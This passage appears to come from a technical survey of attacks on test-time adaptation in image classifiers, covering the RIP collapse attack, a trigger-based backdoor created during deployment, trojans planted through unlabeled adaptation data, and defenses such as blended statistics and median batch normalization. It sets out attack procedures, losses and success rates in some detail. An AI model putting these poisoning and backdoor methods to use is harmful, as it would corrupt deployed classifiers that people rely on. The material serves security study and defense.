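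Hoang and colleagues argue that random augmentation accounts for the rest. Many TTA methods also train on randomly altered copies of each input, such as flipped, rotated or recolored pictures, because mild changes like these don't alter what a picture shows. In the toy model, augmentation adds random noise to each number. Copies of a wrongly labeled input spread out around it, some deeper in the victim class's region, and the boundary moves to include them. The next selection then starts from the new boundary.

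They simulated this with 1,000 inputs and 120 steps:

| Attacker selects wrong predictions | Augmentation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | Collapse: most predictions become the same label |
| No | Yes | No collapse |
| Yes | No | The boundary shifts, but no total collapse |
| Yes | Yes, with slower updates | Partial protection |

The result without augmentation agrees with the calculation above. It is less clear why noise turns a shifted boundary into a collapse. The noise averages to zero, so it doesn't move the center of a group of inputs. It could cause the collapse by widening the left class's curve or by changing the labels of some copies, but the simulation doesn't separate these effects.

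### What the attack did to seven methods

The image experiments ran for 500 rounds with batches of 64. The attacker selected from images with the most severe impulse noise, and Hoang and colleagues repeated each attack ten times, with a different victim class each time. They measured the error on each class every 25 steps, then averaged over classes, steps and trials.

Four of the seven methods are new here. RMT and RoTTA learn with an EMA teacher, and TRIBE trains three networks together. PeTTA, from the 2023 paper, is meant to prevent collapse. It measures how far each class's average features have drifted from those of the source model. When they drift, it slows the updates and pulls the weights back towards their original values.

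Each cell gives the class-averaged error without and with the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 72.9% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| PeTTA | 33.9% → 47.0% | 36.3% → 46.2% | 74.4% → 81.7% |
| RoTTA | 44.9% → 58.7% | 37.5% → 53.5% | 81.1% → 82.4% |
| ROID | 28.4% → 37.2% | 28.9% → 47.3% | 70.6% → 75.4% |
| TRIBE | 45.4% → 55.0% | 36.1% → 56.9% | 77.4% → 79.8% |
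| CoTTA | 31.1% → 34.2% | 42.6% → 43.8% | 75.2% → 75.9% |
| RMT | 28.7% → 35.0% | 33.7% → 41.6% | 71.8% → 75.0% |
| EATA | 29.5% → 34.9% | 29.3% → 42.5% | 75.7% → 75.7% |

The attack did the most damage on CIFAR-100-C, where all seven methods did worse than a model that never adapts. CoTTA did worse than that model even without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, adaptation still helped considerably during the attack. These results are averages that include the early rounds, when the attack had hardly begun, so the error at the end was probably higher.

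The damage goes far beyond the victim class. Completely losing one class out of 100 would raise a model's class-averaged error by at most one point, but ROID's rose by 18. In practice, RIP behaves more like an indiscriminate attack than one aimed at a single class. The table also doesn't measure collapse in the formal sense, because the average error can rise without any class vanishing from the predictions.

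PeTTA had the largest relative increase on CIFAR-10-C (39%) and the largest increase of any kind on ImageNet-C. Its safeguards worked well against the gradual degradation Hoang and colleagues designed them for, but evidently not against an attacker who keeps resubmitting images the model has misclassified.

The effects on ImageNet-C are otherwise small, and EATA's error didn't change at all. One possible reason is that the attacker has too few images to choose from. ImageNet-C has only 50 images per class for each corruption and severity, so the attacker can't fill a batch of 64 with different misclassified images from one class. CIFAR-10-C has 1,000 per class. But CIFAR-100-C has only 100, and the attack was very effective there, so this can't be the whole explanation.

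On CIFAR-10-C, the attack produced a similar pattern whether the corruption was snow, motion blur, JPEG compression or altered contrast, because each caused enough errors for the attacker to use. The attack also worked with every batch size from 8 to 256. It became somewhat more effective as the batch size increased to about 64.

### Whether the attack depends on augmentation

Hoang and colleagues conclude that RIP can succeed only against methods that use random augmentation. They support this with ablations on a simple baseline that resembles CoTTA and updates only $\gamma$ and $\beta$, again on CIFAR-10-C.

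In a comparison of loss functions, two losses that use no augmented copies, plain entropy and a more stable variant called the soft likelihood ratio, held up well. Cross-entropy on augmented copies did worst, and RMT's loss, which also uses them, came in between. This suggests that augmentation may hurt, but the comparison changes the loss and the augmentation together, so it can't show which of the two matters.

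A better test is to vary only the strength of the augmentation. The weakest of five levels rotates each copy by at most 1 degree. The strongest, which is the usual setting in practice, rotates it by up to 15 degrees, changes its color more and adds more noise. For this baseline, stronger augmentation clearly made the attack more damaging.

EATA is the obvious problem for the general claim. Hoang and colleagues say it doesn't train on augmented copies, yet its error on CIFAR-100-C rose by 13 points, more than for RMT (8 points), PeTTA (10) or CoTTA (1), which all use augmentation. They list EATA among the most resilient methods, which fits its results on the other two benchmarks but not this one.

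In the two-Gaussian model, selection alone moves the boundary a long way, which suggests that augmentation might not be necessary. Entropy minimization can also reinforce mistakes without augmented copies, and EATA's filter lets confident mistakes through. The claim that the attack needs augmentation to succeed could still be true if "success" means total collapse, but EATA is a counterexample if it means a much higher error rate, which is what the experiments measure. Su and colleagues found that augmentation protects the model against attacks that alter pixels, so switching it off to resist unmodified images could make the model more vulnerable to altered ones.

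CoTTA's resistance also needs another explanation, since CoTTA uses strong augmentation. Hoang and colleagues attribute the resistance to CoTTA taking its pseudo-labels from the EMA teacher. They say most later methods take them from the student, which receives the gradient updates directly. Switching the baseline from teacher to student labels made it more vulnerable, probably because the teacher's labels are more accurate and give the attacker fewer mistakes to reuse.

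Slower averaging also helps. The baseline's weights follow the same kind of rule as the means in the toy model, where $\alpha$ is the share of the old weights kept. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 steadily reduced the damage, but the damage disappeared only at $\alpha = 1$, where the model no longer adapts.

### Keeping the model close to its source

Hoang and colleagues also tried three defenses on the baseline, each of which ties the adapted model to the source model:

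- Source replay mixes stored training images into the updates.
- A contrastive loss pulls the features of test images towards class averages computed from the training data.
- A weight ensemble averages the updated weights with the source weights after each step.

All three appeared to help, but none removed the risk. Replay and the contrastive loss also need information from the training set, which a TTA system often doesn't have.

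The results for the seven methods are another reason for caution, because several of the methods already include this kind of tie to the source model. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) lists EATA, CoTTA, ROID and PeTTA as having a safeguard against collapse, and RoTTA as having none. On CIFAR-100-C, the attack raised the error of the four protected methods by between 1 point (CoTTA) and 18 points (ROID), and that of RoTTA by 16 points. ROID even uses the same weight averaging as the third defense. A tie to the source model therefore can't be all that protects CoTTA.

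Resetting the model would erase the damage, but also anything useful it had learned. Lim and colleagues try to limit that loss by resetting only when predictions are concentrated in fewer classes than usual, and by starting with the layers nearest the output. They tested this on natural collapse, not on RIP. Since an attacking batch contains only one true class, its predictions would probably be concentrated even if the model were undamaged. That might trigger a reset and stop the attack, but it would also let an attacker erase the adaptation at will.

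### What the attack costs

RIP needs no optimization, but it does need labeled images of the victim class, which the attacker can collect and label by hand.

The number of submissions is a bigger obstacle. Five hundred batches of 64 come to 32,000 images, and Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that the attack occupies the test stream for a long time. That conflicts with Su and colleagues' rule against monopolizing the stream. The RIP experiments vary the victim class, the corruption and the batch size, but not the attacker's share of the traffic, so it is unknown how well RIP works when most of the images come from other people. Correct predictions on those images would presumably pull the boundary back.

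Although the images may look ordinary, a check for duplicates would detect the attack. CIFAR-100-C has at most 100 different images of a class, so the attacker would have to send each one hundreds of times to fill the attacking batches. The attacker could avoid this by collecting new pictures that the model gets wrong, or by cropping the old ones slightly, though the cropped images would no longer be unmodified.

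A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no reply to RIP and no later black-box attack on continual TTA. *FedPoisonTTP* (2025), which attacks models that several parties adapt together, tests white-box and grey-box attackers. Nguyen and Nguyen compare their own grey-box attack with four earlier ones, but not with RIP. Hoang and colleagues suggest a stronger version of RIP that would use the returned probabilities as well as the labels, for example to pick the mistakes the model is most confident in.

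## Attacks that affect only inputs carrying a trigger

An operator without true labels can't measure a deployed model's accuracy, but can count how often the model predicts each label. Suppose a batch contains 200 traffic signs, 20 of each of ten kinds, and an attacker wants one stop sign classified as a speed limit. The malicious samples change statistics or weights that apply to every image, so a change that causes the model to misclassify one stop sign tends to have the same effect on similar stop signs. If the model classifies all 20 as speed limits, the operator sees 40 speed limits and no stop signs.

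Nguyen and Nguyen call such attacks class-wise and apply the term to most earlier work, but some of that work doesn't fit. The Distribution Invading Attack targets a single image and has a stealthy version that has little effect on the others, while the attacks of Su and colleagues and Rifat and colleagues, as originally published, don't aim for a chosen label. The worry about detection is still reasonable, because any operator who counts labels would notice an attack that pushes most predictions towards one class.

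In May 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen published an attack meant to change predictions only for images that carry a chosen visual pattern, called a trigger, regardless of class. Security researchers call such hidden behavior a backdoor or trojan. Attackers normally plant one before deployment by tampering with the training data or the weights, but this attack starts with a clean source model and creates the backdoor while the model is in use.

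### How the trigger reaches its victims

The attacker knows the source model but not the adaptation method, the current weights or anyone else's images. The malicious samples have to be in the same batch as the triggered images, and the service adapts to that batch before it returns predictions.

Unlike earlier attacks, this one also requires other people's images to contain the trigger before they reach the service. Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that the attacker could stick a patch on an object that a victim's camera will photograph, or put a marker into content that a victim's application will process. Neither method requires the attacker to see the resulting images.

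The triggers in the experiments are better suited to being added to an image digitally than to being placed in the physical scene. One is a faint sine wave across the whole image, another is a pattern in all four corners, and a third slightly warps the picture. A sticker on a road sign would be harder to plan for because it would appear at varying sizes, angles and positions.

An attacker who can alter a victim's file might also fool the model directly by adding a perturbation computed on the source model, which would need no malicious samples or adaptation. The trigger's advantage is that it has almost no effect without the malicious samples. Triggered images then receive the attacker's label less than 4% of the time, so the attacker can switch the effect on and off, and someone inspecting the source model would find no backdoor.

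### Rehearsing on the attacker's own images

Because the attacker can't see other users' images, the malicious samples have to work in batches whose contents are unknown. The attacker prepares for this by rehearsing on many random batches made from their own images. Each of the 500 rounds goes as follows:

1. Split the images at random into three groups. Between 5 and 20% play the victims, 40 to 60% play the malicious samples, and the rest play the benign samples.
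2. Add the trigger to the victims and the current perturbations to the malicious samples. Leave the benign samples alone.
3. Run the whole batch through the source model and compute an attack loss and a stealth loss.
4. Adjust the perturbations, keeping every color value within 16/255 of the original.

Every image plays a malicious sample in some rounds, so each ends up with its own perturbation. The attacker then submits all of them.

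With $\hat V$ for the triggered victims, $\hat S$ for the perturbed samples and $B$ for the benign ones, the two losses are

$$L_{\text{cls}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f([\hat V,\hat S,B])|_{\hat V},\ y'\big), \qquad L_{\text{stl}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p([V,S,B])|_B\ \big\|\ p([\hat V,\hat S,B])|_B\big).$$

The attack loss $L_{\text{cls}}$ is low when the model gives the triggered images the attacker's label $y'$. The stealth loss $L_{\text{stl}}$ compares the predictions for the benign images in two versions of the batch, one with the trigger and perturbations and one with the clean originals $V$ and $S$. It is zero if the attack doesn't change those predictions.

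Nguyen and Nguyen describe the procedure as meta-learning that simulates adaptation, but their algorithm computes both losses on the source model and doesn't simulate a weight update. The malicious pixels can therefore influence the victims only through the batch statistics, as in the shortcut that Wu and colleagues used. This is why the attacker doesn't need to know the adaptation method, and why the malicious samples must be in the same batch as the victims.

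### Combining two conflicting gradients

The gradients of the two losses conflicted in 99.9% of the rehearsal steps, meaning that a small step to reduce one loss would increase the other. This is probably because the same mean and variance normalize both the triggered and the benign images. The perturbations must shift these statistics to move triggered images into a new class, but the surest way to protect the benign predictions is to leave them unchanged.

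Adding the gradients together would give both goals equal standing, but a stealthy attack that fails is worthless to the attacker. Nguyen and Nguyen therefore start from the attack gradient $a$ and allow only a limited correction that takes the stealth gradient $c$ into account:

$$d = a + \rho\,\frac{M^{-1}g_w}{\sqrt{g_w^\top M^{-1} g_w}}, \qquad g_w = wa + (1-w)c, \qquad M = I + \lambda uu^\top .$$

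The step changes the perturbations by $-\eta d$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The radius $\rho$ is half the length of $a$, so the correction never outweighs the attack gradient. The method chooses the weight $w$, between 0 and 1, so that $d$ maximizes the smallest improvement across all weightings of the two losses.

The matrix $M$ penalizes some corrections more than others. The unit vector $u$ points from the direction of $a$ towards the direction of $c$. The coefficient is $\lambda = \kappa(1-s)$, where $s$ is the cosine similarity of the two gradients and $\kappa$ is a setting. The more the gradients conflict, the less the correction may move along $u$. The permitted corrections form an ellipse instead of a circle.

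A two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose both gradients have length 1 and meet at 120 degrees. For a small step, the losses change by these amounts, multiplied by the step size:

| Direction of the step | Attack loss | Stealth loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack gradient alone | −1.00 | +0.50 |
| Sum of the two gradients | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| Correction within a circle | −0.75 | 0 |
| Correction within an ellipse ($\kappa$ = 10) | −1.19 | +0.23 |

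The circle keeps the stealth loss constant but slows the attack. The ellipse lowers the attack loss faster than any other option here, partly because its step is longer. It also lets the stealth loss rise, but by less than the attack gradient alone would.

Nguyen and Nguyen prove that a suitably small step in this direction always lowers the attack loss. Forcing the pixels back within their limit can break that guarantee, but in practice only about 3% of the steps failed to lower the loss. The guarantee applies to the attacker's simulation on the source model, so the attack can still fail against the deployed model.

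The value of $\kappa$ was 10 for the CIFAR benchmarks but only 0.01 for ImageNet-C. At 0.01, the ellipse is at most 1% narrower than the circle, so it can't explain why the attack works on ImageNet-C.

### How often the trigger works

The experiments use batches of 200 images and put the trigger on 5% of the images, taken from different classes. The adaptation methods are TENT, RPL, EATA, SAR and DeYO, a newer method related to TENT. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on the triggered images.

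| Benchmark | Trigger | TENT, no attack | TENT, attacked | Range over the five methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | Sine wave | 2.9% | 89.6% | 89.6–95.9% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Corner patches | 2.8% | 79.3% | 79.3–93.3% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Sine wave | 0.1% | 66.9% | 66.9–81.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Corner patches | 0.9% | 88.0% | 88.0–93.5% |
| ImageNet-C | Sine wave | 0% | 96.8% | 95.2–97.0% |
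| ImageNet-C | Corner patches | 0.1% | 92.3% | 88.5–92.5% |

The barely visible warping trigger succeeded 81 to 99.7% of the time. The attack keeps much of its effect against median normalization and entropy filters, but an EMA teacher weakens it more than either does.

These rates depend on the attacker supplying half of every batch, or 100 of the 200 images. The appendix gives this ratio, which comes from Su and colleagues. When the attacker's share varied evenly between 10 and 50% from batch to batch, the average ASR fell to about 60%. When the share was usually near 10%, the ASR fell to about 38%. Wu and colleagues needed a much smaller share on ImageNet-C, but their attacker had no pixel limit and could see the victim's image.

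Success also rises with the number of triggered images in the batch, so an attacker waiting for one particular victim would presumably succeed less often than the rates in the table.

Replacing ResNet-32 with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10-C reduced the sine-wave trigger's success rate to between 41 and 76%, depending on the method, but on ImageNet-C the two networks were about equally vulnerable. As with the Distribution Invading Attack, heavier corruption helps the attacker, and images with altered brightness are among the hardest to attack. With TENT and the sine wave on CIFAR-100-C, the ASR rose from 55% at the mildest corruption level to 77% at the most severe.

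Nguyen and Nguyen compare their attack with those of Rifat and colleagues and Su and colleagues. In their original form, neither of the other two exceeds 9% on any benchmark, but they were built for a different goal, so a fairer comparison uses their losses in the same rehearsal procedure. The Feature Collapse Attack then reaches 92.1% against TENT on ImageNet-C with the sine wave, close to the new attack's 96.8%, so rehearsal seems to account for most of the success there. On CIFAR-10-C the gap is much wider, with the Feature Collapse Attack at 54.8% and the new attack at 89.6%.

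### How stealthy the attack is

Two measures of stealth compare the model's predictions on images without a trigger under attack and under ordinary adaptation. Entropy drift is the distance between the two distributions of prediction entropy. Augmentation disagreement is how much the attack changes the rate at which the model gives an image and an altered copy of it different labels. Lower values mean a stealthier attack.

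An ablation on CIFAR-10-C with the sine-wave trigger, averaged over the adaptation methods, shows what the stealth objective contributes:

| How the attacker combines the losses | ASR | Entropy drift | Augmentation disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack loss only | 87.4% | 0.245 | 20.12 |
| Sum of both losses | 37.7% | 0.078 | 5.81 |
| PCGrad | 38.6% | 0.153 | 10.17 |
| CAGrad | 48.7% | 0.165 | 10.96 |
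| Correction within a circle | 79.9% | 0.218 | 16.64 |
| Correction within an ellipse | 91.0% | 0.225 | 20.19 |

PCGrad and CAGrad, which are standard techniques for reconciling conflicting gradients, give neither goal priority. They make the attack stealthier but reduce its success by about half.

The full method is barely stealthier than an attack that ignores stealth. Its entropy drift is 8% lower, but its augmentation disagreement is slightly higher. This agrees with the two-dimensional example, in which the elliptical correction favors the attack and lets the stealth loss rise. By these measures, the method mainly improves the success rate.

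The full method makes the attack stealthier by largely removing the visible spikes in the frequency of some labels that appear when only the attack loss is optimized. On CIFAR-10-C, the KL divergence between the label frequencies with and without the attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for the adapted Feature Collapse Attack.

That figure probably leaves out the triggered images. Suppose the ten classes are equally common, 5% of other users' images carry the trigger, and the model assigns the attacker's label to 90% of those. That label's share of the predictions for these users then rises from 10% to 14%, which alone gives a divergence of about 0.008.

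Matching label frequencies also doesn't prove that the benign predictions are correct. If the model labels ten cats as dogs and ten dogs as cats, the totals stay the same. The stealth measures don't include the benign error rate, which would have been easy to calculate from the benchmark labels. The results therefore give much stronger evidence that the trigger works than that only triggered images are misclassified.

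#### What an operator could still notice

The published measures may detect changes that an operator couldn't distinguish from normal variation in traffic, because the operator has no attack-free version of the same batch for comparison. But the operator sees every image in the batch, including the triggered and malicious ones that the measures exclude.

Repeated labels would be the easiest sign to spot when there are many classes. In a batch of 200 images drawn evenly from ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes, most labels don't appear, so five or more triggered images with the same label would stand out unless users often submit runs of similar pictures. On CIFAR-10-C, where each label appears about 20 times per batch, an operator might need to combine many batches to notice the excess.

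The malicious samples also have lower entropy than benign ones, so a filter that removes uncertain images will let them through. However, an operator who tracks the whole entropy distribution might notice that predictions on half the traffic have become unusually confident. The operator could also alter images and check whether their predicted labels change, since the attack shifts the result considerably.

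A defender could also classify each image a second time using the source model and its stored statistics, which malicious samples can't affect. The two models will often disagree on corrupted images, but disagreements that repeatedly favor one label would be suspicious. The second pass requires extra computation, and nobody appears to have tested this defense against the attack. Nguyen and Nguyen mention, but don't test, monitoring for gradual change over time and for unusual internal features.

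A defense that tries to remove triggers from images before classification lowered the success rate of the corner patches on CIFAR-10-C from 79–93% to 51–66%.

### Trojans in unlabeled adaptation data

An attacker can also plant a trigger through the unlabeled data that an operator uses to adapt a model before deployment. *Protecting Model Adaptation from Trojans in the Unlabeled Data* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2024) considers an operator who obtains a whole unlabeled dataset from a malicious supplier, trains on it repeatedly and then deploys the adapted model. The supplier never sees the source model and doesn't know which adaptation method the operator will use.

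In ordinary data poisoning, the attacker adds a trigger to some images and gives them a false label. Test-time adaptation uses no labels, so the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. The source model tends to classify these images correctly, and adaptation reinforces its predictions, so the model learns to treat the trigger as further evidence for that class. After deployment, the trigger can cause the model to assign images of other classes to the target class.

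Sheng and colleagues tested this on OfficeHome, a dataset of pictures of 65 kinds of everyday objects. They blended a cartoon image into the pictures of one class, which made up about 2.5% of the data. The ASR was 80.8% with the adaptation method SHOT and 86.9% with another method, NRC. Accuracy on clean images fell by only 0.2 points with either method, which is direct evidence of stealth that is missing for the test-time attack.

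The supplier doesn't need true labels to find pictures of the target class. With a computed perturbation as the trigger, choosing the images with CLIP, a public image-recognition model, gave an ASR of 90.7% for SHOT, compared with 75.8% when choosing by true labels. The CLIP selection may have worked better because it could also include images from outside the class that resembled it.

Sheng and colleagues propose a defense called DiffAdapt. It assumes that a poisoned image's content and trigger both push the model toward the target label, so random noise should change the model's prediction less than it would for a clean image. DiffAdapt adapts the model once, measures this sensitivity for each predicted class, and then adapts again from the start with less weight on the insensitive classes. With SHOT on OfficeHome, it reduced the ASR from 75.8% to 2.6% for the computed trigger, but only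 from 80.8% to 69.6% for the cartoon trigger. It also doubles the computation and needs the full dataset in advance, so it doesn't suit a service that must classify each batch as it arrives.

A trojan planted this way stays in the deployed weights, so the supplier doesn't need to be involved once the model is in use. Nguyen and Nguyen measured success only in batches that contained the attacker's images, so it is unknown whether their trigger would keep working after the attacker stops submitting images. Sheng and colleagues expect lasting trojans to be harder to plant through online adaptation because its weight updates are very small.

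## Defenses that make the batch statistics robust

An operator could stop attacks on the shared batch statistics by using the statistics stored from training instead, but those fit corrupted images badly. Wu and colleagues tried three remedies. One makes the network less sensitive to shifted statistics, and the other two limit how far the attacker can shift them. A year later, *MedBN* proposed replacing the mean with a median.

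### Hardened source models

The perturbed images used in adversarial training also shift the batch statistics, so Wu and colleagues expected a network trained on them to tolerate such shifts. They took two adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks from a public collection and attacked them through TeBN on ImageNet-C. The table lists the networks by their lead authors' names, Salman and Engstrom.

| Source model | ASR, 20 malicious samples | ASR, 40 malicious samples | Accuracy with TeBN | Accuracy without adaptation |
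| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 100% | 100% | 52.2% | 39.8% |
| Salman | 52.8% | 92.5% | 53.5% | 30.7% |
| Engstrom | 44.2% | 77.6% | 53.1% | 31.0% |

Adversarial training forces the attacker to send more malicious images, but it doesn't stop the attack. In a batch of 200 images, it lowered the attack's success rate by about 80 percentage points when 8 were malicious and roughly halved it when 20 were. With 40, the attack again succeeded most of the time.

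On ImageNet-C, this protection does not reduce accuracy as long as the system keeps adapting. If an operator had to switch adaptation off during an attack, accuracy would be 31% instead of 40%.

Hardening the model lowers accuracy by only 2 to 3 points on CIFAR-10-C, but by much more on CIFAR-100-C. There, with TeBN, a standard Wide ResNet-28 classifies 68.8% of the images correctly, while two hardened versions reach 57.1% and 54.3%. The standard model gets 56.4% without adaptation. An operator willing to accept that accuracy could skip adaptation, which would leave no shared statistics to attack.

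The protection also depends on the kind of perturbation. Rifat and colleagues attacked a hardened network trained on changes of up to 8/255 per color value. When their attack limited the overall size of the change instead, it raised TeBN's error on CIFAR-10-C by 4.2 points, about twice as much as under the per-value limit.

An operator can use an adversarially trained model without access to the training process, as Wu and colleagues did by downloading theirs. *MedBN* therefore goes too far in dismissing adversarial training as infeasible for test-time adaptation because operators usually lack that access. The objection does hold when no such model is available for the operator's task.

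### Mixing in the training statistics

The other two remedies from Wu and colleagues bring back the stored statistics. One blends them with those of the test batch:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\mu_s + (1-\tau)\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = \tau\sigma_s^2 + (1-\tau)\sigma_t^2,$$

where $s$ marks the training statistics and $t$ the test batch's. Setting $\tau = 0$ gives TeBN, and $\tau = 1$ gives the original model. (The explanation in the published paper has this the wrong way round, as the preprint did. The accuracy results confirm the formula, because at $\tau = 1$ the model is exactly as accurate as one that never adapts.)

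Blending multiplies the effect of each malicious activation on the mean and variance by $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.6$, 20 malicious samples therefore have about as much influence as 8 would have had, at least for small changes. If a share $p$ of the batch has the same enormous activation, every benign value in the channel normalizes to roughly

$$-\sqrt{\frac{(1-\tau)\,p}{1-p}},$$

which is −0.21 for one malicious sample in ten, compared with −0.33 without blending. The benign values still all end up at the same number, so an attacker can still flatten a channel.

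A moderate amount of blending costs little. These are accuracies on ImageNet-C without an attack:

| $\tau$ | Standard model | Salman model | Engstrom model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 52.2% | 53.5% | 53.1% |
| 0.4 | 52.8% | 53.5% | 53.2% |
| 0.6 | 53.3% | 52.9% | 52.5% |
| 0.8 | 52.2% | 49.6% | 48.8% |
| 0.9 | 49.2% | 43.6% | 42.7% |
| 1 | 39.8% | 30.7% | 31.0% |

Wu and colleagues chose 0.6, which lowered the attack's success rate on the hardened models to about 20% with 20 malicious samples.

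Their remaining defense is based on the finding that the attack distorts the statistics mainly in the last few layers. They kept $\tau$ at 0.6 in the earlier layers and used only the training statistics in the last ones. Doing this in the last 8 of the standard model's 53 normalization layers cut the attack's success rate by about 40 points and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Extending it to the last 32 layers lowered accuracy by 7 points.

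Together, blending and the change to the last layers lowered the success rate by about 50 points for the standard model and 40 for the hardened ones. The change to the last layers seems to account for most of the drop on the standard model. That fits the estimate above, because 8 malicious samples are still enough for most attacks to succeed on an undefended ImageNet-C model. With 40 malicious samples, the two changes lowered the standard model's rate by only about 20 points, so roughly four in five attacks still succeeded.

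An operator also has no labels to help choose $\tau$ and the number of layers. Wu and colleagues could see in their benchmark results where accuracy begins to fall, and they concede that the settings are hard to choose without this information.

#### Later tests of mixed statistics

*MedBN* reports that, on the more heavily corrupted images of severity 5, this defense lowered the success rate of the targeted attack on ImageNet-C from 97.8% to 32.2%. The defense helped much less against the indiscriminate attack, reducing the benign error rate from 81.5% to 77.3%. It may work better against the targeted attack because that attack has to move one image into one particular class, whereas almost any disturbance helps an indiscriminate attack.

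Sometimes the defense increased the error rate. On low-contrast CIFAR-100-C images under the indiscriminate attack, the error rate was 77.6% with mixed statistics and 64.4% with plain TeBN. The training statistics probably fit these images so badly that using them did more harm than the attack.

Rifat and colleagues tried several weights against their label-free attack on CIFAR-10-C, where TeBN has an error rate of 20.0% without an attack.

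| Weight on the training statistics | TeBN's benign error rate under attack |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 38.9% |
| 0.4 | 37.7% |
| 0.6 | 36.2% |
| 0.8 | 34.2% |

Even the highest weight removes only a quarter of the increase. They object that the best weight varies between adaptation methods, but their results give little evidence of this, because 0.8 is the best or within 0.1 points of the best for all five methods. A better objection is that no weight brought any method's error below 33%. They don't report the error at each weight without an attack, so some of the remaining error may come from the poorer fit of the training statistics.

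### Replacing the mean with a median

Mixing reduces the attacker's influence by a fixed factor, which an attacker can offset with larger activations or more images. A median limits that influence in a different way. In distributed learning, a server can combine updates from many computers by taking a median, so that a few faulty ones can't control the result. *MedBN* applies the idea to batch normalization. For each channel $c$, median batch normalization (MedBN) computes

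$$\eta_c = \mathrm{med}\{z_{bchw}\}, \qquad \rho_c^2 = \mathrm{mean}\{(z_{bchw}-\eta_c)^2\},$$

over all images $b$ and all positions $h, w$ in each image. It then normalizes with $\eta_c$ and $\rho_c$ in place of the usual mean and standard deviation. It needs no retraining and works with any adaptation method that uses batch statistics.

The case for the median rests on a theorem about $n$ numbers, of which an attacker controls $m$:

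- Even with $m = 1$, the attacker can move the mean as far as they like.
- If $m < n/2$, the attacker can move the median only by a limited amount.

Suppose all $m$ malicious values in a batch of $n$ equal the benign mean plus $L$. The batch mean then differs from the benign mean by $mL/n$, which grows without limit as $L$ does.

The median always stays within the range of the benign values. If it lay above all $n-m$ of them, more than half of the total would be below the median, which is impossible. The same argument rules out a median below every benign value. The attacker therefore can't move the median further than the width of the benign range.

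That range may still be wide. If all the malicious values lie above the benign ones, the median moves to the benign value with a share $0.5/(1-p)$ of the benign values below it, where $p$ is the malicious share. The attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C with TeBN rises along with this limit:

| Malicious samples out of 200 | Highest benign percentile the median can reach | ASR, ordinary normalization | ASR, MedBN |
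| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 53rd | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 56th | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 63rd | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 71st | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 83rd | 99.5% | 38.3% |

The theorem also covers only one layer with fixed benign values. In a deep network, any change the attacker causes in one layer alters the benign activations that reach the next, so the benign range can shift.

#### The spread is still an average

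The theorem does not protect the mean of squares in the formula for $\rho_c^2$. In the earlier batch of nine benign values (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2) and one malicious value of 11, the median stays at 1, as it was without the attack. But the squared distances from the median add up to 106, so $\rho$ is $\sqrt{10.6}$, or 3.26, and a benign 2 normalizes to 0.31.

*MedBN* also considers measuring the spread with the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median of the values' distances from their median. In this example, the MAD is 1 with or without the malicious value.

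| Benign activation | No attack, ordinary | Attacked, ordinary | Attacked, MedBN | Attacked, MAD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.22 | −0.65 | −0.31 | −1 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0 | 0.31 | 1 |

MedBN puts the benign values back on the correct sides of zero, so the 2s survive if the network then sets negative values to zero. But the values stay compressed. The gap between a benign 2 and a benign 0 is 0.61, slightly less than the 0.65 with ordinary normalization. If the malicious value rises from 11 to 101, the benign 2 normalizes to 0.03. So a single malicious sample can still make a channel useless for the whole batch.

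MAD would prevent this, but it reduces accuracy too much. On ImageNet-C with no attack, it raised TeBN's error from 66.6% to 85.1%, which is higher than ordinary normalization's error under the indiscriminate attack.

Part of that loss may be avoidable. The network learned its weights with standard deviations, and for bell-shaped data the MAD is only about 0.67 times the standard deviation. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 to correct for this, but the published formula omits this factor, so activations would come out about 50% too large at each layer. It is an open question whether the correction would make the method work well, since real activations aren't exactly bell-shaped.

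### How well MedBN did in its own tests

The main tests use the Distribution Invading Attack with no pixel limit, at corruption severity 5. The attacker controls 40 of 200 images on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 of 200 on ImageNet-C. "Mixed" in the table is the defense from Wu and colleagues, and the other rows use TeBN with different normalization.

| Benchmark | Normalization | ASR, targeted attack | Benign error, no attack | Benign error, indiscriminate attack |
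| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10-C | Ordinary | 83.9% | 14.9% | 31.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | Mixed | 33.9% | 15.3% | 28.0% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MedBN | 19.2% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| CIFAR-10-C | MAD | 2.9% | 18.4% | 23.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Ordinary | 91.8% | 40.1% | 59.8% |
| CIFAR-100-C | Mixed | 16.6% | 41.7% | 55.4% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MedBN | 2.8% | 40.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100-C | MAD | 0.1% | 46.1% | 53.4% |
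| ImageNet-C | Ordinary | 97.8% | 66.6% | 81.5% |
| ImageNet-C | Mixed | 32.2% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| ImageNet-C | MedBN | 0.4% | 69.6% | 69.7% |
| ImageNet-C | MAD | 0.3% | 85.1% | 85.0% |

MedBN defends better than mixed statistics against both the targeted and the indiscriminate attack on every benchmark. On the CIFAR benchmarks, it removes most of the targeted attack's success but only 56 to 61% of the indiscriminate attack's damage. On ImageNet-C, it stops both attacks almost completely.

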